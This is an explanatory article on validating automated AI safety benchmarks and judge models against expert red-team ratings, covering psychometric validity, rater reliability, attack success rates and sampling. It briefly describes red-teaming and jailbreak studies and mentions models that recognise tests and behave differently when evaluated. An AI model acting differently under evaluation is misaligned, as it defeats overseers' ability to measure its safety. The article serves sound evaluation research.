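# Validating automated AI safety evaluations against expert red-team ratings, and when that can replace validation against later incidents

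## What concurrent and predictive validity mean for an AI safety test

An automated safety evaluation gives an AI model a fixed or machine-generated set of prompts or scenarios, then uses a program or another model to score how often or how badly the tested model behaves unsafely. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors run these tests before a model is released to the public. Validation checks whether the scores support the conclusions people draw from them. An evaluator can compare the scores with the judgements of specialists who attacked the same models at about the same time, or wait and compare them with how the models behave in public use. Psychologists, who faced the same choice with tests of people, call agreement in the first comparison concurrent validity and agreement in the second predictive validity.

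Suppose a developer has benchmark scores for twelve models, its own and its competitors', and ratings from a team of experts who spent days trying to make each model misbehave. The scores and ratings agree well, and models with bad scores mostly have bad ratings. The developer now has a thirteenth model ready. The benchmark takes an afternoon, but the experts are unavailable for two months, and the developer must decide today whether the benchmark can guide the release. The developer is worried about harm after release, which neither the scores nor the ratings record.

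### What the two columns contain

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide by nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out how outside evaluators should run automated tests. A program can mark the simplest items, multiple-choice questions, by matching. Open-ended answers have to be read, often by a judge model, which is a language model that labels another model's answers, here as safe or unsafe. The Network tells evaluators to check the judge's labels against human labels on a representative sample. It also warns that automation encourages evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily, which may not be what they care about. The guide deals mainly with tests of what models can do and doesn't cover red-teaming or tests of how models tend to behave, so safety evaluators have to apply its advice outside its intended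 scope.

In red-teaming, people, or programs they run, deliberately try to make a system produce the behaviour its developer wants to prevent. An expert red-team rating is a specialist's judgement of how unsafe a model or an answer is, made after trying such an attack or reading the results of one.

Both columns may rest on an attack success rate, the share of attempts that elicit harm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate of something nobody observes directly. Write J = 1 when the judge counts response R to prompt P as a success, and J = 0 when it does not. Over n attempts the observed rate is

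A = (1/n) × Σ J(R; P).

The goal is to estimate α, the average of s(R; P) over all the attacks that matter, where s is the verdict an adjudicator would give by applying the policy perfectly. A can differ from α because the judge's verdicts differ from s, or because the n prompts are a poor sample of the attacks that matter. The paper compares this to a drug trial, where the survival rate among the trial's patients is undisputed but the claim that the drug works is about patients outside the trial.

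A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two columns of figures rise and fall together. The criterion is the measure an evaluator validates a test against, and the correlation between the two is the validity coefficient. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not measurement error, from 0 to 1. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a common index of reliability for ratings and reflects how far raters agree when they score the same items. Evaluators often don't measure this agreement. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion does not describe the whole field. He also points out that high agreement can mislead, because raters who all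 see the same distorted material will agree about the distortion.

### The definitions of 1955

The standard definitions of concurrent and predictive validity come from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). To study either, the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion on the same subjects, and computes a correlation. The study is of predictive validity if the criterion is measured some time after the test, and of concurrent validity if both are measured at essentially the same time.

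They name two occasions for a concurrent study. The first is when one test might replace another, such as a multiple-choice spelling test in place of dictation. The second is when a test is meant to match a contemporary judgement, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. The developer's twelve pairs of figures suit both purposes, because they provide evidence on whether the benchmark can spare the experts a round of work and whether its verdict roughly matches the one they would give this week.

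In a predictive study, the developer would record the benchmark scores, release the models, and later count deployment incidents, meaning reported events in which a released system caused or nearly caused harm. It could instead measure a production misbehaviour rate, the share of real conversations in which reviewers or a detection program find a specified kind of undesired behaviour. Either takes months, and by then newer models may have replaced the ones in the study. Models that the developer held back also never produce an outcome, so the study covers only those that looked safe enough to release. A correlation over part of a range is usually lower than one over the whole, a problem psychometricians call range restriction.

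Expert ratings are available sooner or more cheaply than data on later incidents, so there is a strong temptation to use them as a surrogate, a measure that takes the place of the outcome of real interest. The idea is as old as the definitions of concurrent and predictive validity. *Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993), a history of the subject, mentions using concurrent data as a shortcut to predictive data in its account of the four types of validity that the American Psychological Association codified in 1954. Spiker and McCandless, two psychologists of the period, proposed as a general rule that if a new test predicts scores on an established one, the established test's known predictive power carries over to the new test. Cronbach and Meehl replied that this inference is accurate only when the two tests correlate so highly that they share almost all of their reliable variation.

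Their condition is stricter than it sounds. Let higher figures mean "less safe" throughout, and suppose the benchmark correlates 0.8 with the expert ratings, while the ratings correlate 0.5 with later harm. The benchmark's own correlation with later harm can then lie anywhere in the interval

0.8 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.5²)),

which runs from −0.12 to 0.92. At the bottom of the interval, whatever lets the experts foresee harm is exactly what the benchmark misses. And the figure of 0.5 is itself generous to the developer, who has no evidence at all that the ratings forecast anything.

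*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* sets out the profession's rules for testing in the United States. AERA, APA and NCME, the national associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, publish it jointly. The 1974 edition states that concurrent validity "reflects only the status quo at a particular time" and that nobody should substitute it for predictive validity without a suitable supporting rationale. Researchers can therefore make the substitution if they can explain why the passage of time should make no difference in their case. The 2014 edition also suggests checking whether concurrent and predictive studies in the same field have tended to give the same results. Personnel psychologists have a record of such comparisons to consult.

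For AI models, there are specific reasons to think that time may make a difference. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The Network's guide lists this tendency, known as evaluation awareness, as a threat to any conclusion about real use. Some faults also appear only in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that rely on outdated information, and treats pre-deployment evaluation as inadequate for such problems.

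A developer who uses expert ratings to forecast incidents changes what the criterion is as well as when it is measured. Shepard thought it odd that the literature on testing had dwelt on the criterion's timing and neglected its content. Her complaint fits AI safety closely. An expert rating describes what a skilled attacker can get out of a model. A deployment incident also depends on who uses the model, how many users there are, what they want, and what other safeguards are in place. If the experts repeated their attack six months after release, their new ratings would be a later criterion but still not a count of harm.

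### Validity belongs to a use of the scores

Each interpretation of a test score needs its own evidence of validity. A mathematics test, for example, may be good evidence of what pupils have learned but poor evidence of how they will do in a later course. In 1955 it was normal to speak of a valid test, but psychometricians have since dropped the phrase. Shepard traces the change to Cronbach, who wrote in 1971 that one validates "not a test, but an interpretation of data". By 2014, the *Standards* called the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

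Shepard gives the example of school readiness tests, which some schools use to decide which children should wait a year before kindergarten. She argues that a correlation between the test and later school performance does not justify this practice, because the school is implicitly claiming that low-scoring children benefit from waiting. The studies she cites found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm. Similarly, a developer that uses a benchmark as a release gate is implicitly claiming that delaying or retraining a low-scoring model reduces harm. The developer would need some reason to believe this even if the scores predicted harm.

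Recent guidance on AI evaluation takes the same view. The Network asks evaluators to consider whether they want to measure an abstract concept or predict a real-world outcome before they choose a benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the safety evaluation of language models, places claims about future or deployed behaviour under predictive validity and treats agreement with related measures as a separate question. It recommends that evaluators state the intended interpretation, the population, the test procedure and the decision at stake before drawing conclusions from a difference between scores. For the developer, that would mean writing down either "this benchmark approximates our red team's opinion of chat models" or "this benchmark forecasts misuse in the first six months". The twelve pairs of figures are evidence only for the first claim.

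### Agreement as convergent evidence

If we call the expert ratings a criterion, we assume that they are the better measure. Cronbach and Meehl were uneasy about this assumption when nobody can directly observe the trait of interest. They imagine four tests and a psychiatrist's rating of the same trait, all positively correlated. The psychiatrist goes by a patient's speech, posture and manner, and the tests draw on a partly different sample of the patient's behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl say it would be arbitrary to treat the rating as the truth and the tests as attempts to predict it, and sensible to conclude that the five measures "all assess some common factor".

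Psychometricians call agreement between measures of the same or a similar attribute "convergent evidence", and the term fits the developer's case. A benchmark and a red team both provoke a model and observe its responses, and both are imperfect samples of how it responds to provocation in general. Expert judgement also has weaknesses as a standard. Whether we treat the ratings as a criterion or as a convergent measure affects what a disagreement means. If the ratings are the criterion and a model scores well on the benchmark but badly with the experts, the benchmark is wrong. If the two are convergent measures, either may be wrong, or there may not be a single attribute to measure. Over time, people can even come to trust a new measure more than the one they first checked it against. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first accepted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of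 hot and cold, and later trusted it over that sense.

AI safety may not be a single attribute. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but among benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often near zero or negative. The team also looked for discriminant evidence, meaning that measures of different attributes correlate less than measures of the same attribute. Refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones) were clearly distinct, and models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal. The researchers do not conclude that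 the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may have many sides. But a developer cannot assume that a benchmark labelled "safety" measures the same thing that experts rate as "safety".

### Ranking, estimating and certifying

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It adds that these benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. The developer is short of experts, but whether the benchmark is sufficient depends on which of three claims the developer wants to support with it.

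The most modest claim is a ranking, such as that a new model is safer than nine others and less safe than three. A correlation with expert ratings directly supports this claim, insofar as the experts' own ordering is right, because correlation depends on the models' relative scores and not on their absolute level. For example, if three models have harm rates of 2, 4 and 6 per cent on one measure and 20, 40 and 60 per cent on another, the two measures have a correlation of 1.

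Ignoring the level becomes a problem when the developer wants to estimate how often harm occurs, for instance to work out how many staff it needs to handle reports. Suppose a judge model catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. A model whose true rate is 1 per cent will show a measured rate of 0.9 + 1.98, or about 2.9 per cent. One with a true rate of 2 per cent will show about 3.8 per cent. The models are ranked correctly, but the first figure is nearly three times the true rate. An estimate therefore needs a judge with known error rates. It also needs prompts that resemble what users send, in the right proportions, whereas benchmark designers and red-teamers both pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble. Statistical modelling solves part of the problem. In AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate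 "generalized accuracy", which means accuracy beyond the particular questions in the test. This extends a result to more questions of the same kind, but the evaluator must still show that users ask questions of that kind.

Neither a ranking nor an average score is enough to certify that a harm is absent. A developer who assures a regulator that a model will not explain how to make a nerve agent is making a claim about every prompt that anyone might try. The Network accordingly recommends average scores for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and the two can differ widely. If a prompt produces a harmful answer in 1 per cent of attempts, an attacker who sends it fifty times has roughly a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published studies use "attack success rate" for both single-attempt and best-of-many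 results. Agreement with experts adds little to a certification that a harm is absent, because a benchmark and a red team that both find no harmful answers agree perfectly, yet may have missed the same successful attack.

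## Checking whether expert red-team ratings are a sound standard of comparison

The developer with twelve scored models wants to know how well its benchmark matches the experts' ratings, which depends partly on how accurate those ratings are. If they contain a lot of random error, even a good benchmark will correlate poorly with them. But a benchmark will correlate well with ratings that are consistently wrong if it makes the same mistakes.

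### What the experts found and how they judged it

An expert red-team rating combines what the attackers elicited with how severely someone judged it. Suppose a team spends two days on a model, elicits nothing worse than a vague outline of how to make a toxin, and gives a mild rating. The model may be fairly safe, or the team may have missed a much more dangerous answer. Another team might elicit a detailed recipe and still give a mild rating because its members think the recipe is easy to find online. *ASSERT* (2026), a proposed procedure for auditing generative AI, treats elicitation and judging as separate choices, either of which can change the reported rate while the audited system stays the same.

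Elicitation varies a great deal. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and identifies thirteen dimensions on which they differ. Some exercises lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some stated no expertise requirement, while others recruited licensed professionals.

The team then varied the instructions and held everything else fixed. They adapted five real instruction texts to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm either very broadly or very specifically than when they fell in between. Instructions with examples were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions with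 explicit definitions of harm were associated with fewer. Because the attacker was a language model, the experiment doesn't measure how much human teams would differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools as further influences, and notes that some research casts doubt on whether red-teaming gives reproducible results.

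Studies of agreement usually give several experts the same transcripts, which makes variation between red teams easy to overlook. Suppose the variance in a set of ratings consists of 50 parts real difference between models, 30 parts luck and skill of the team that attacked each model, and 20 parts disagreement between judges. Two judges who read the same transcripts share the first 80 parts, so the reliability estimated from their agreement would be 0.80. If a second team attacked the models afresh and another judge rated its transcripts, the old and new ratings would share only 50 parts, for a reliability of 0.50. Unless the developer also hired more teams, adding judges could not raise the reliability above 50/80, or about 0.63.

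A developer can measure how much the ratings depend on the red team by having two teams independently attack some of the same models. None of the agreement studies described next did this, so their figures cover only agreement in judging.

### Two panels with very different results

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented mental-health messages. The messages varied in clinical severity and in how openly the imagined user described the problem. The study concerns expert safety ratings in general rather than red-teaming, because the messages were not attacks. After a 90-minute calibration session, each psychiatrist rated every answer on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it. Two scales covered the severity and likelihood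 of potential harm, and the others covered qualities such as correctness and empathy.

The researchers report ICC(2,1), a form of the intraclass correlation that estimates the reliability of a single rater's score. Pooled over all eight scales, it was 0.269, so only about 27 per cent of the variance reflected differences between the answers. It was 0.186 for severity of harm and lowest, at 0.087, for "boundaries", which covers how clearly the model explained its limits and recommended professional help.

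The psychiatrists generally disagreed most about the most serious material. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm, but in the paper's breakdown it was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

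In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found far closer agreement among experts. FUSE is a framework for measuring how much a model would help someone misuse dangerous knowledge, applied mainly to chemistry and biology. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety each scored fifty dialogues and fifty answers to single hazardous questions. In each dialogue, an automated red-team agent pressed a model for dangerous help over five rounds. The specialists' score sheets showed neither the model's name nor the automated judge's score. The single-rater ICC was 0.912 for the dialogues and 0.853 for the answers. One specialist was consistently stricter, averaging 51 out of 100 on the dialogues while the others averaged 62 and 63.

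### What may explain the gap

Experts can agree about mental health as well as chemistry. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports good agreement on suicide risk, one of the subjects that divided the psychiatrists. Bentley, Belli and colleagues were validating VERA-MH, a benchmark developed at their own company, Spring Health. Six of the company's clinicians rated ninety simulated conversations, three to each conversation, between chatbots and models playing users at various levels of suicide risk. Krippendorff's alpha, an index of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.77. By comparison, alpha was 0.800 and 0.817 for the two FUSE tasks, but 0.147 for the psychiatrists and almost zero for their ratings of the severity of harm. The comparison is rough because the studies used different kinds of scale,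 but a gap this large needs an explanation other than the topic.

The rubrics probably explain part of the difference in agreement. The Spring Health clinicians filled in a thirty-item form, with many items about specific acts, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The FUSE specialists also had fairly concrete descriptions, on a scale from no information to operational instructions. Their total was the sum of four sub-scores, and errors in sub-scores tend to cancel when added. They agreed least on "innovation", or how far an answer goes beyond what is publicly documented (alpha 0.535). The psychiatrists also had written descriptions for every level, but had to make broader judgements, such as how deep an answer's empathy was. They saw only an isolated reply, and one said that each rater might be imagining a different patient.

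The choice of raters also matters. Jafari and colleagues deliberately picked psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations. The Spring Health clinicians shared an employer, trained together and received feedback after every thirty conversations. Some of their agreement may reflect their company's conventions, and clinicians from another company might agree with them less. Even so, when two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

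I suspect the spread of the answers also explains a good deal. Reliability is the share of the total variance, true plus error, that comes from true differences between the rated items, so it depends on how much those items differ. If the experts' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the true values have a standard deviation of 25 points, the reliability is 625/725, or 0.86. If the same experts rate items whose true values have a standard deviation of only 5 points, it is 25/125, or 0.20.

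The psychiatrists may have been in the second position. Their average scores for severity of harm were 4.3, 3.9 and 4.7, on a scale where the rubric gives a 5 to an answer with no foreseeable harm. If most of the answers were fairly safe, there was little true variation for the raters to detect. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a similar case, where the reliability of one safety measure was only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, not because the raters disagreed much. The developer could run into this too if its twelve models all refuse almost everything, since even careful experts would then produce ratings with low reliability.

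The last part of the explanation is that some experts rate more strictly than others. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, so it counts a constant difference between a strict and a lenient rater as error. When Jin and colleagues rescaled the strict specialist's scores for the fifty answers, the ICC rose from 0.853 to 0.907. Strictness doesn't affect a ranking if every expert rates every model, because it shifts all the models' scores by the same amount. But if the experts divide the models among themselves, a model can look unsafe merely because the strict expert rated it. The developer should therefore have each expert rate all twelve models, or at least a common subset.

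### How unreliable ratings limit a correlation

The average of several raters is more reliable than one rater, because some of their errors cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula says how much more. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k comparable raters has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The ICC for the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings is 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.807 / 1.538, or about 0.525, which matches the figure the researchers report. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha for scores that decide a deployment. To reach 0.80 on the ICC, the study would have needed eleven psychiatrists, or eighteen for severity of harm alone.

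Error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, an effect that psychometricians call attenuation. If the true values correlate at ρ, the correlation we should expect to observe is

r(observed) = ρ × √(R(test) × R(ratings)).

A perfectly reliable benchmark that tracks the true values exactly, so that ρ and R(test) are both 1, has an expected correlation of √0.525, or about 0.72, with the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings. A developer who had decided beforehand to accept only benchmarks that correlate with the experts at 0.8 or higher would probably reject even this benchmark.

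Under the usual assumptions, a judge model can match the experts' consensus more closely than the experts match one another, although Jin and colleagues say it can't. This is possible because the average of the experts' scores contains less error than any one expert's scores. A single-rater reliability of 0.853 gives 0.946 for the average of three experts, and the highest correlation a judge model could have with that average is the square root of 0.946, or 0.97. Bentley and colleagues found something similar, with an alpha of 0.81 between their judge model and the clinicians' consensus, against 0.77 among the clinicians.

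The formula also works in reverse. If the developer observes a correlation of 0.6, and the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9, the corrected value is

0.6 / √(0.9 × 0.525) ≈ 0.87.

This figure estimates how the two measures would correlate if neither contained any error. It is reasonable for a theorist who wants to know whether the benchmark and the experts measure the same thing. The developer, though, has to decide using the benchmark as it is, errors included, so it should correct only for the error in the ratings. That gives 0.6 / √0.525, or about 0.83.

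### When the correction misleads

The accuracy of a corrected correlation depends on the reliability estimate used to correct it. The figure of 0.269 describes ratings of single answers, pooled over eight scales, whereas the developer is comparing whole models. Averaging over many answers removes some error, but models may differ less than answers do, so the reliability of model-level ratings could be higher or lower. The developer therefore needs to estimate reliability from its own experts' ratings of its own models. If each expert rates every model and only the ranking matters, it should use the version of the ICC that ignores constant differences in strictness. Otherwise it will underestimate reliability and overcorrect the correlation.

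Small samples make this problem worse, because correcting for measurement error widens the confidence interval as well as raising the estimate. With twelve models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.87. After correction for error in both measures, the interval is 0.06 to 1.27, which includes impossible values because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

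The most serious problem arises when the experts disagree on principle. The correction assumes that each rating is a true value plus random error, and that the benchmark doesn't share the error. Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists' ratings violated the first assumption. In interviews, one psychiatrist said the first question about any answer was whether it could hurt someone. Another worried more about cold answers that would make the user close the chat and not come back. The third stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only when the model explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including nearly all of those the first psychiatrist had given a 4.

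Suppose two experts each apply their own standard with perfect consistency, but their scores correlate at only 0.3. If their scores are equally spread out, a benchmark that reproduces the first expert's scores exactly will correlate at 0.81 with the average of the two. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, that average has a reliability of 0.46, so the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.81 / √0.46, or about 1.19. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so this figure is a sign that the correction treated one expert's opinion as error and that the benchmark shares that opinion. With a slightly less faithful benchmark, the corrected figure might have been a believable 0.95. The developer would then have had no warning and would have reported near-perfect agreement with expert judgement, even though the second expert would dispute many of the benchmark's verdicts.

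It is harder than the paper suggests to tell how much of the psychiatrists' disagreement was principled. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't separate a firm difference of standards from inconsistency. The paper also describes the third psychiatrist as the strictest throughout, partly because this rater gave the highest scores on the two harm scales, which the paper interprets as more harm. In the printed rubric, high scores on those scales mean less harm. If the raters followed the rubric, the third psychiatrist was the most lenient about harm and the strictest about boundaries, which doesn't fit the paper's account of a single demanding outlook. The interviews are still good evidence that the psychiatrists had different standards for boundaries, but they don't show that inconsistency played only a small part in their other disagreements.

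People who build safety benchmarks are also divided over how to interpret low agreement between raters. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Some saw low agreement as an obstacle to overcome, and one described repeated training sessions and several rounds of annotation with clinicians. Others thought it reflected real differences of opinion about what is safe. More training will probably raise agreement in either case, but Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussion can produce conformity instead of independent judgement.

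Repeat ratings would help show whether experts disagree because of noise or because they have different standards. The developer could give each expert some of the same transcripts a few weeks later, in a different order. If the experts reproduce their own scores but still disagree with each other, they have different standards, and averaging their ratings hides that. It would then be more honest to report the benchmark's correlation with each expert separately and say whose standard it follows. If the experts can't reproduce their own scores, most of the disagreement is noise, and the developer can average the ratings and apply the correction with more justification.

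### When the experts are no better than the test

High agreement doesn't show that the experts are right. The FUSE specialists agreed closely about which answers a poisoner could most easily use, but the study did not test whether the instructions would work. In the mental-health study, one psychiatrist pointed out that the profession is only 54 per cent accurate at predicting suicide risk. The psychiatrist found it odd to hold AI to an extremely high standard when psychiatrists don't have a great grasp of safety.

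Cronbach and Meehl use a small case to show why they doubt that a psychiatrist's rating can be treated as the truth. Suppose we want to know whether patients who count the dots in one figure of a drawing test are compulsively rigid, and we use a psychiatrist's rating of rigidity as the criterion. One patient doesn't count the dots, yet the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. When we ask why, we learn that the patient seemed easygoing but straightened a crooked desk blotter, which decided the rating. Counting dots may be as good or as poor a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. They add that even a routine report of such a study describes the psychiatrist's qualifications and contact with the patients, which readers need to know to judge whether the criterion is any good.

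A red-team rating should also be reported with the team's hours, access and instructions. If a team rated a model as safe after three hours without access to its tools, a benchmark that rates it as unsafe may have sampled more of its behaviour. But a red team can adapt to the model's responses, which a fixed set of prompts can't do. Without these details, nobody can tell which result deserves more trust. Feffer and colleagues call red-team results uninterpretable without the instructions that produced them.

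Checking a test against a fallible criterion can still be useful. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a test can start from a poor criterion and end up better than it, which they call the "bootstraps" effect. The thermometer was first judged by its agreement with the sense of touch. But observers also agreed well about the height of the mercury, and the readings revealed regularities that touch was too imprecise to show, such as samples of the same material melting at almost the same reading. Finally, the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands.

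The paper's other example is the Binet intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements, and would have discarded otherwise. By the 1950s, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for whatever was distorting the teachers' view or holding back the child's work. I find this example less convincing than the thermometer, because the paper offers no theory that supports the test as the kinetic theory supports the thermometer, and a profession can come to prefer its test to its original criterion out of habit.

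For a safety benchmark to become a better standard than the experts in the same way, it must first agree with them to some extent, as was necessary for the thermometer. It must also be consistent, and benchmarks often are. When Bentley and colleagues ran each of their four judge models five times on the same conversations, each judge's ratings agreed across runs with an alpha of at least 0.92. But consistency is easy to achieve, since even a program that gives every model a score of 50 is perfectly consistent.

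A harder requirement is that the benchmark show patterns that the experts' ratings obscure. Its scores should worsen when researchers remove a model's safety training and recover when they restore it, and both changes should be clearer than in the ratings. The scores should also change little when someone rewords the prompts. Cases where the benchmark scores and expert ratings differ would be especially informative. The developer could give each disputed model to a fresh team with more time and no knowledge of either result. If the fresh teams' findings repeatedly matched the benchmark, the developer would have good reason to trust it over a quick expert rating, but would still have learned nothing about harm after release.

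AI safety has no accepted theory, comparable to the kinetic theory, that explains both why a model behaves unsafely and why a given benchmark detects it. Unlike a thermometer, a benchmark can also become less reliable once people depend on it, because developers can train their models on the kinds of prompt it contains. A benchmark that outperformed the experts on last year's models would therefore have to be checked against new red-team ratings of this year's models.

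## Running the comparison between the automated scores and the experts

Once the developer knows how reliable its experts are, it can compare their ratings of the twelve models with the benchmark's scores. The trustworthiness of the comparison depends largely on steps taken before anyone calculates a correlation.

### Planning the study

The developer should first write down whether it will use the benchmark to rank models or to apply a pass mark, because the choice of statistic depends on this. A correlation is enough for ranking, but a pass mark needs absolute agreement. Caban recommends measuring absolute agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) when two fixed raters give continuous scores. If the raters sort every item into unordered categories, Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is suitable.

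Next, the developer keeps the model's version, standing instructions, tools and any filters around it the same throughout the comparison, because all of these affect the model's behaviour. In the FUSE study of chemical and biological misuse, three Claude models returned nothing in 68 to 79 per cent of dialogue turns, which Jin and colleagues attribute to a filter outside the model. They counted silence as a refusal. Claude Opus 4 then scored 89.9 out of 100 for resisting the attacker, but only 72.8 on the dialogues with at least one visible reply. If the developer's benchmark runs with such a filter and its red team works without one, they are testing two different systems. The developer also needs to keep the judge model's version and instructions the same.

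The sample of models should cover the range in which the developer will make decisions, including some models it would refuse to release. To sample answers, the developer could start from the method in a study from the research organisation FAR.AI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked an automated scorer of jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. Red-teaming specialists on the team, who were not experts in chemistry or biology, labelled 600 answers. The team drew 400 from two models that were often jailbroken, half of which the scorer had marked as successful jailbreaks, and 200 at random from two models that were rarely jailbroken. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80. The scorer agreed with the final human labels on 89.0 per cent of the answers. It wrongly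 flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless answers and missed 23.6 per cent of the harmful ones.

Sampling equal numbers of answers that the automated judge flagged and passed ensures that the sample contains enough harmful answers, but it distorts the error rates. For example, a judge might flag 1,000 of 10,000 answers. If 900 of the flagged answers and 450 of the 9,000 passed answers are harmful, the judge misses 450 of 1,350 harmful answers, or 33 per cent. A balanced sample of 200 flagged and 200 passed answers would contain about 180 harmful answers that were flagged and 10 that were passed, so the judge would appear to miss only 10 of 190, or 5 per cent. To correct this, the developer has to weight each flagged answer by 5 and each passed answer by 45, the number of answers each one represents in the full set.

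The raters should not know which model wrote an answer or what automated score it received. The FUSE specialists worked this way. Blinding red-teamers is harder, because someone who talks to a model for two days may recognise it. The developer can instead have other experts rate the transcripts in random order, with the model names removed. It should also withhold the ratings from the people who tune the benchmark until the tuning is finished.

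Timm and colleagues added a second round in which people relabelled, again blind, every answer where the scorer and the human label had differed. This corrects human mistakes, but it can only raise the measured agreement, because only disputed answers are relabelled. Answers that the person and the scorer both got wrong are never reviewed. Including a random sample of undisputed answers in the second round would show how common these shared mistakes are.

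Finally, the developer writes down the statistic, the cut-offs and the rules for leaving out data before it sees the ratings. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test of eight open-weight models, left one of twelve kinds of attack out of its quantitative results because its automated evaluator could not handle it. That may well be the right decision, but a developer who makes it after seeing the correlation can choose the version that looks better. Trying out many scores can also produce a good-looking result by chance. If ten independent benchmarks have no relation to the experts' ratings, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant correlation at the usual 5 per cent level.

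### Judging answers and comparing models

The developer can validate the judge model by checking whether it labels individual answers as the experts do, and the benchmark by checking whether its scores for whole models agree with the experts' rankings or ratings. Validating the judge is easier because one model can supply hundreds of answers, but a judge that agrees with the experts does not guarantee a good benchmark.

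One reason is that the judge may make more mistakes on some models than on others. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, on average,

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Take two models that both give harmful answers 10 per cent of the time, and a judge that catches 90 per cent of the harmful answers from each. If the FPR is 0.05 on the first model and 0.15 on the second, the observed rates are

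0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5 per cent, and

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 22.5 per cent.

The benchmark scores make one of two equally safe models look two-thirds more dangerous than the other, even though the judge's ratings match the experts' on 90 per cent of answers when each model supplies the same number. Most people would call that level of agreement a successful validation.

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look more harmful than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate of harmful answers is 50 per cent for both systems, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each. The observed rates are 60 and 46 per cent because the judge's mistakes are split differently between harmful and harmless answers for each system. They also cite a study whose judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude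 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for every system tested.

The automated scores can also disagree with the experts' ratings because the benchmark's prompts cover different risks from the ones the experts test. If the prompts are about stolen passwords and the experts spend their time on toxins, even a judge that labels every answer correctly won't fix the disagreement.

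A judge that is mediocre on single answers may still order models well, because random errors cancel when the developer averages over many answers. Jin and colleagues had five other judge models rescore some of the FUSE material. On single answers, these judges' scores correlated with the main judge's at only 0.42 to 0.58. When the researchers averaged the scores for each of the twelve models, the main judge's ranking correlated at 0.78 with the ranking from the five judges' mean. For the dialogues, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.85 before averaging and 0.99 after. These figures compare judges with other judges, so they illustrate the effect of averaging but do not show that any ranking is right.

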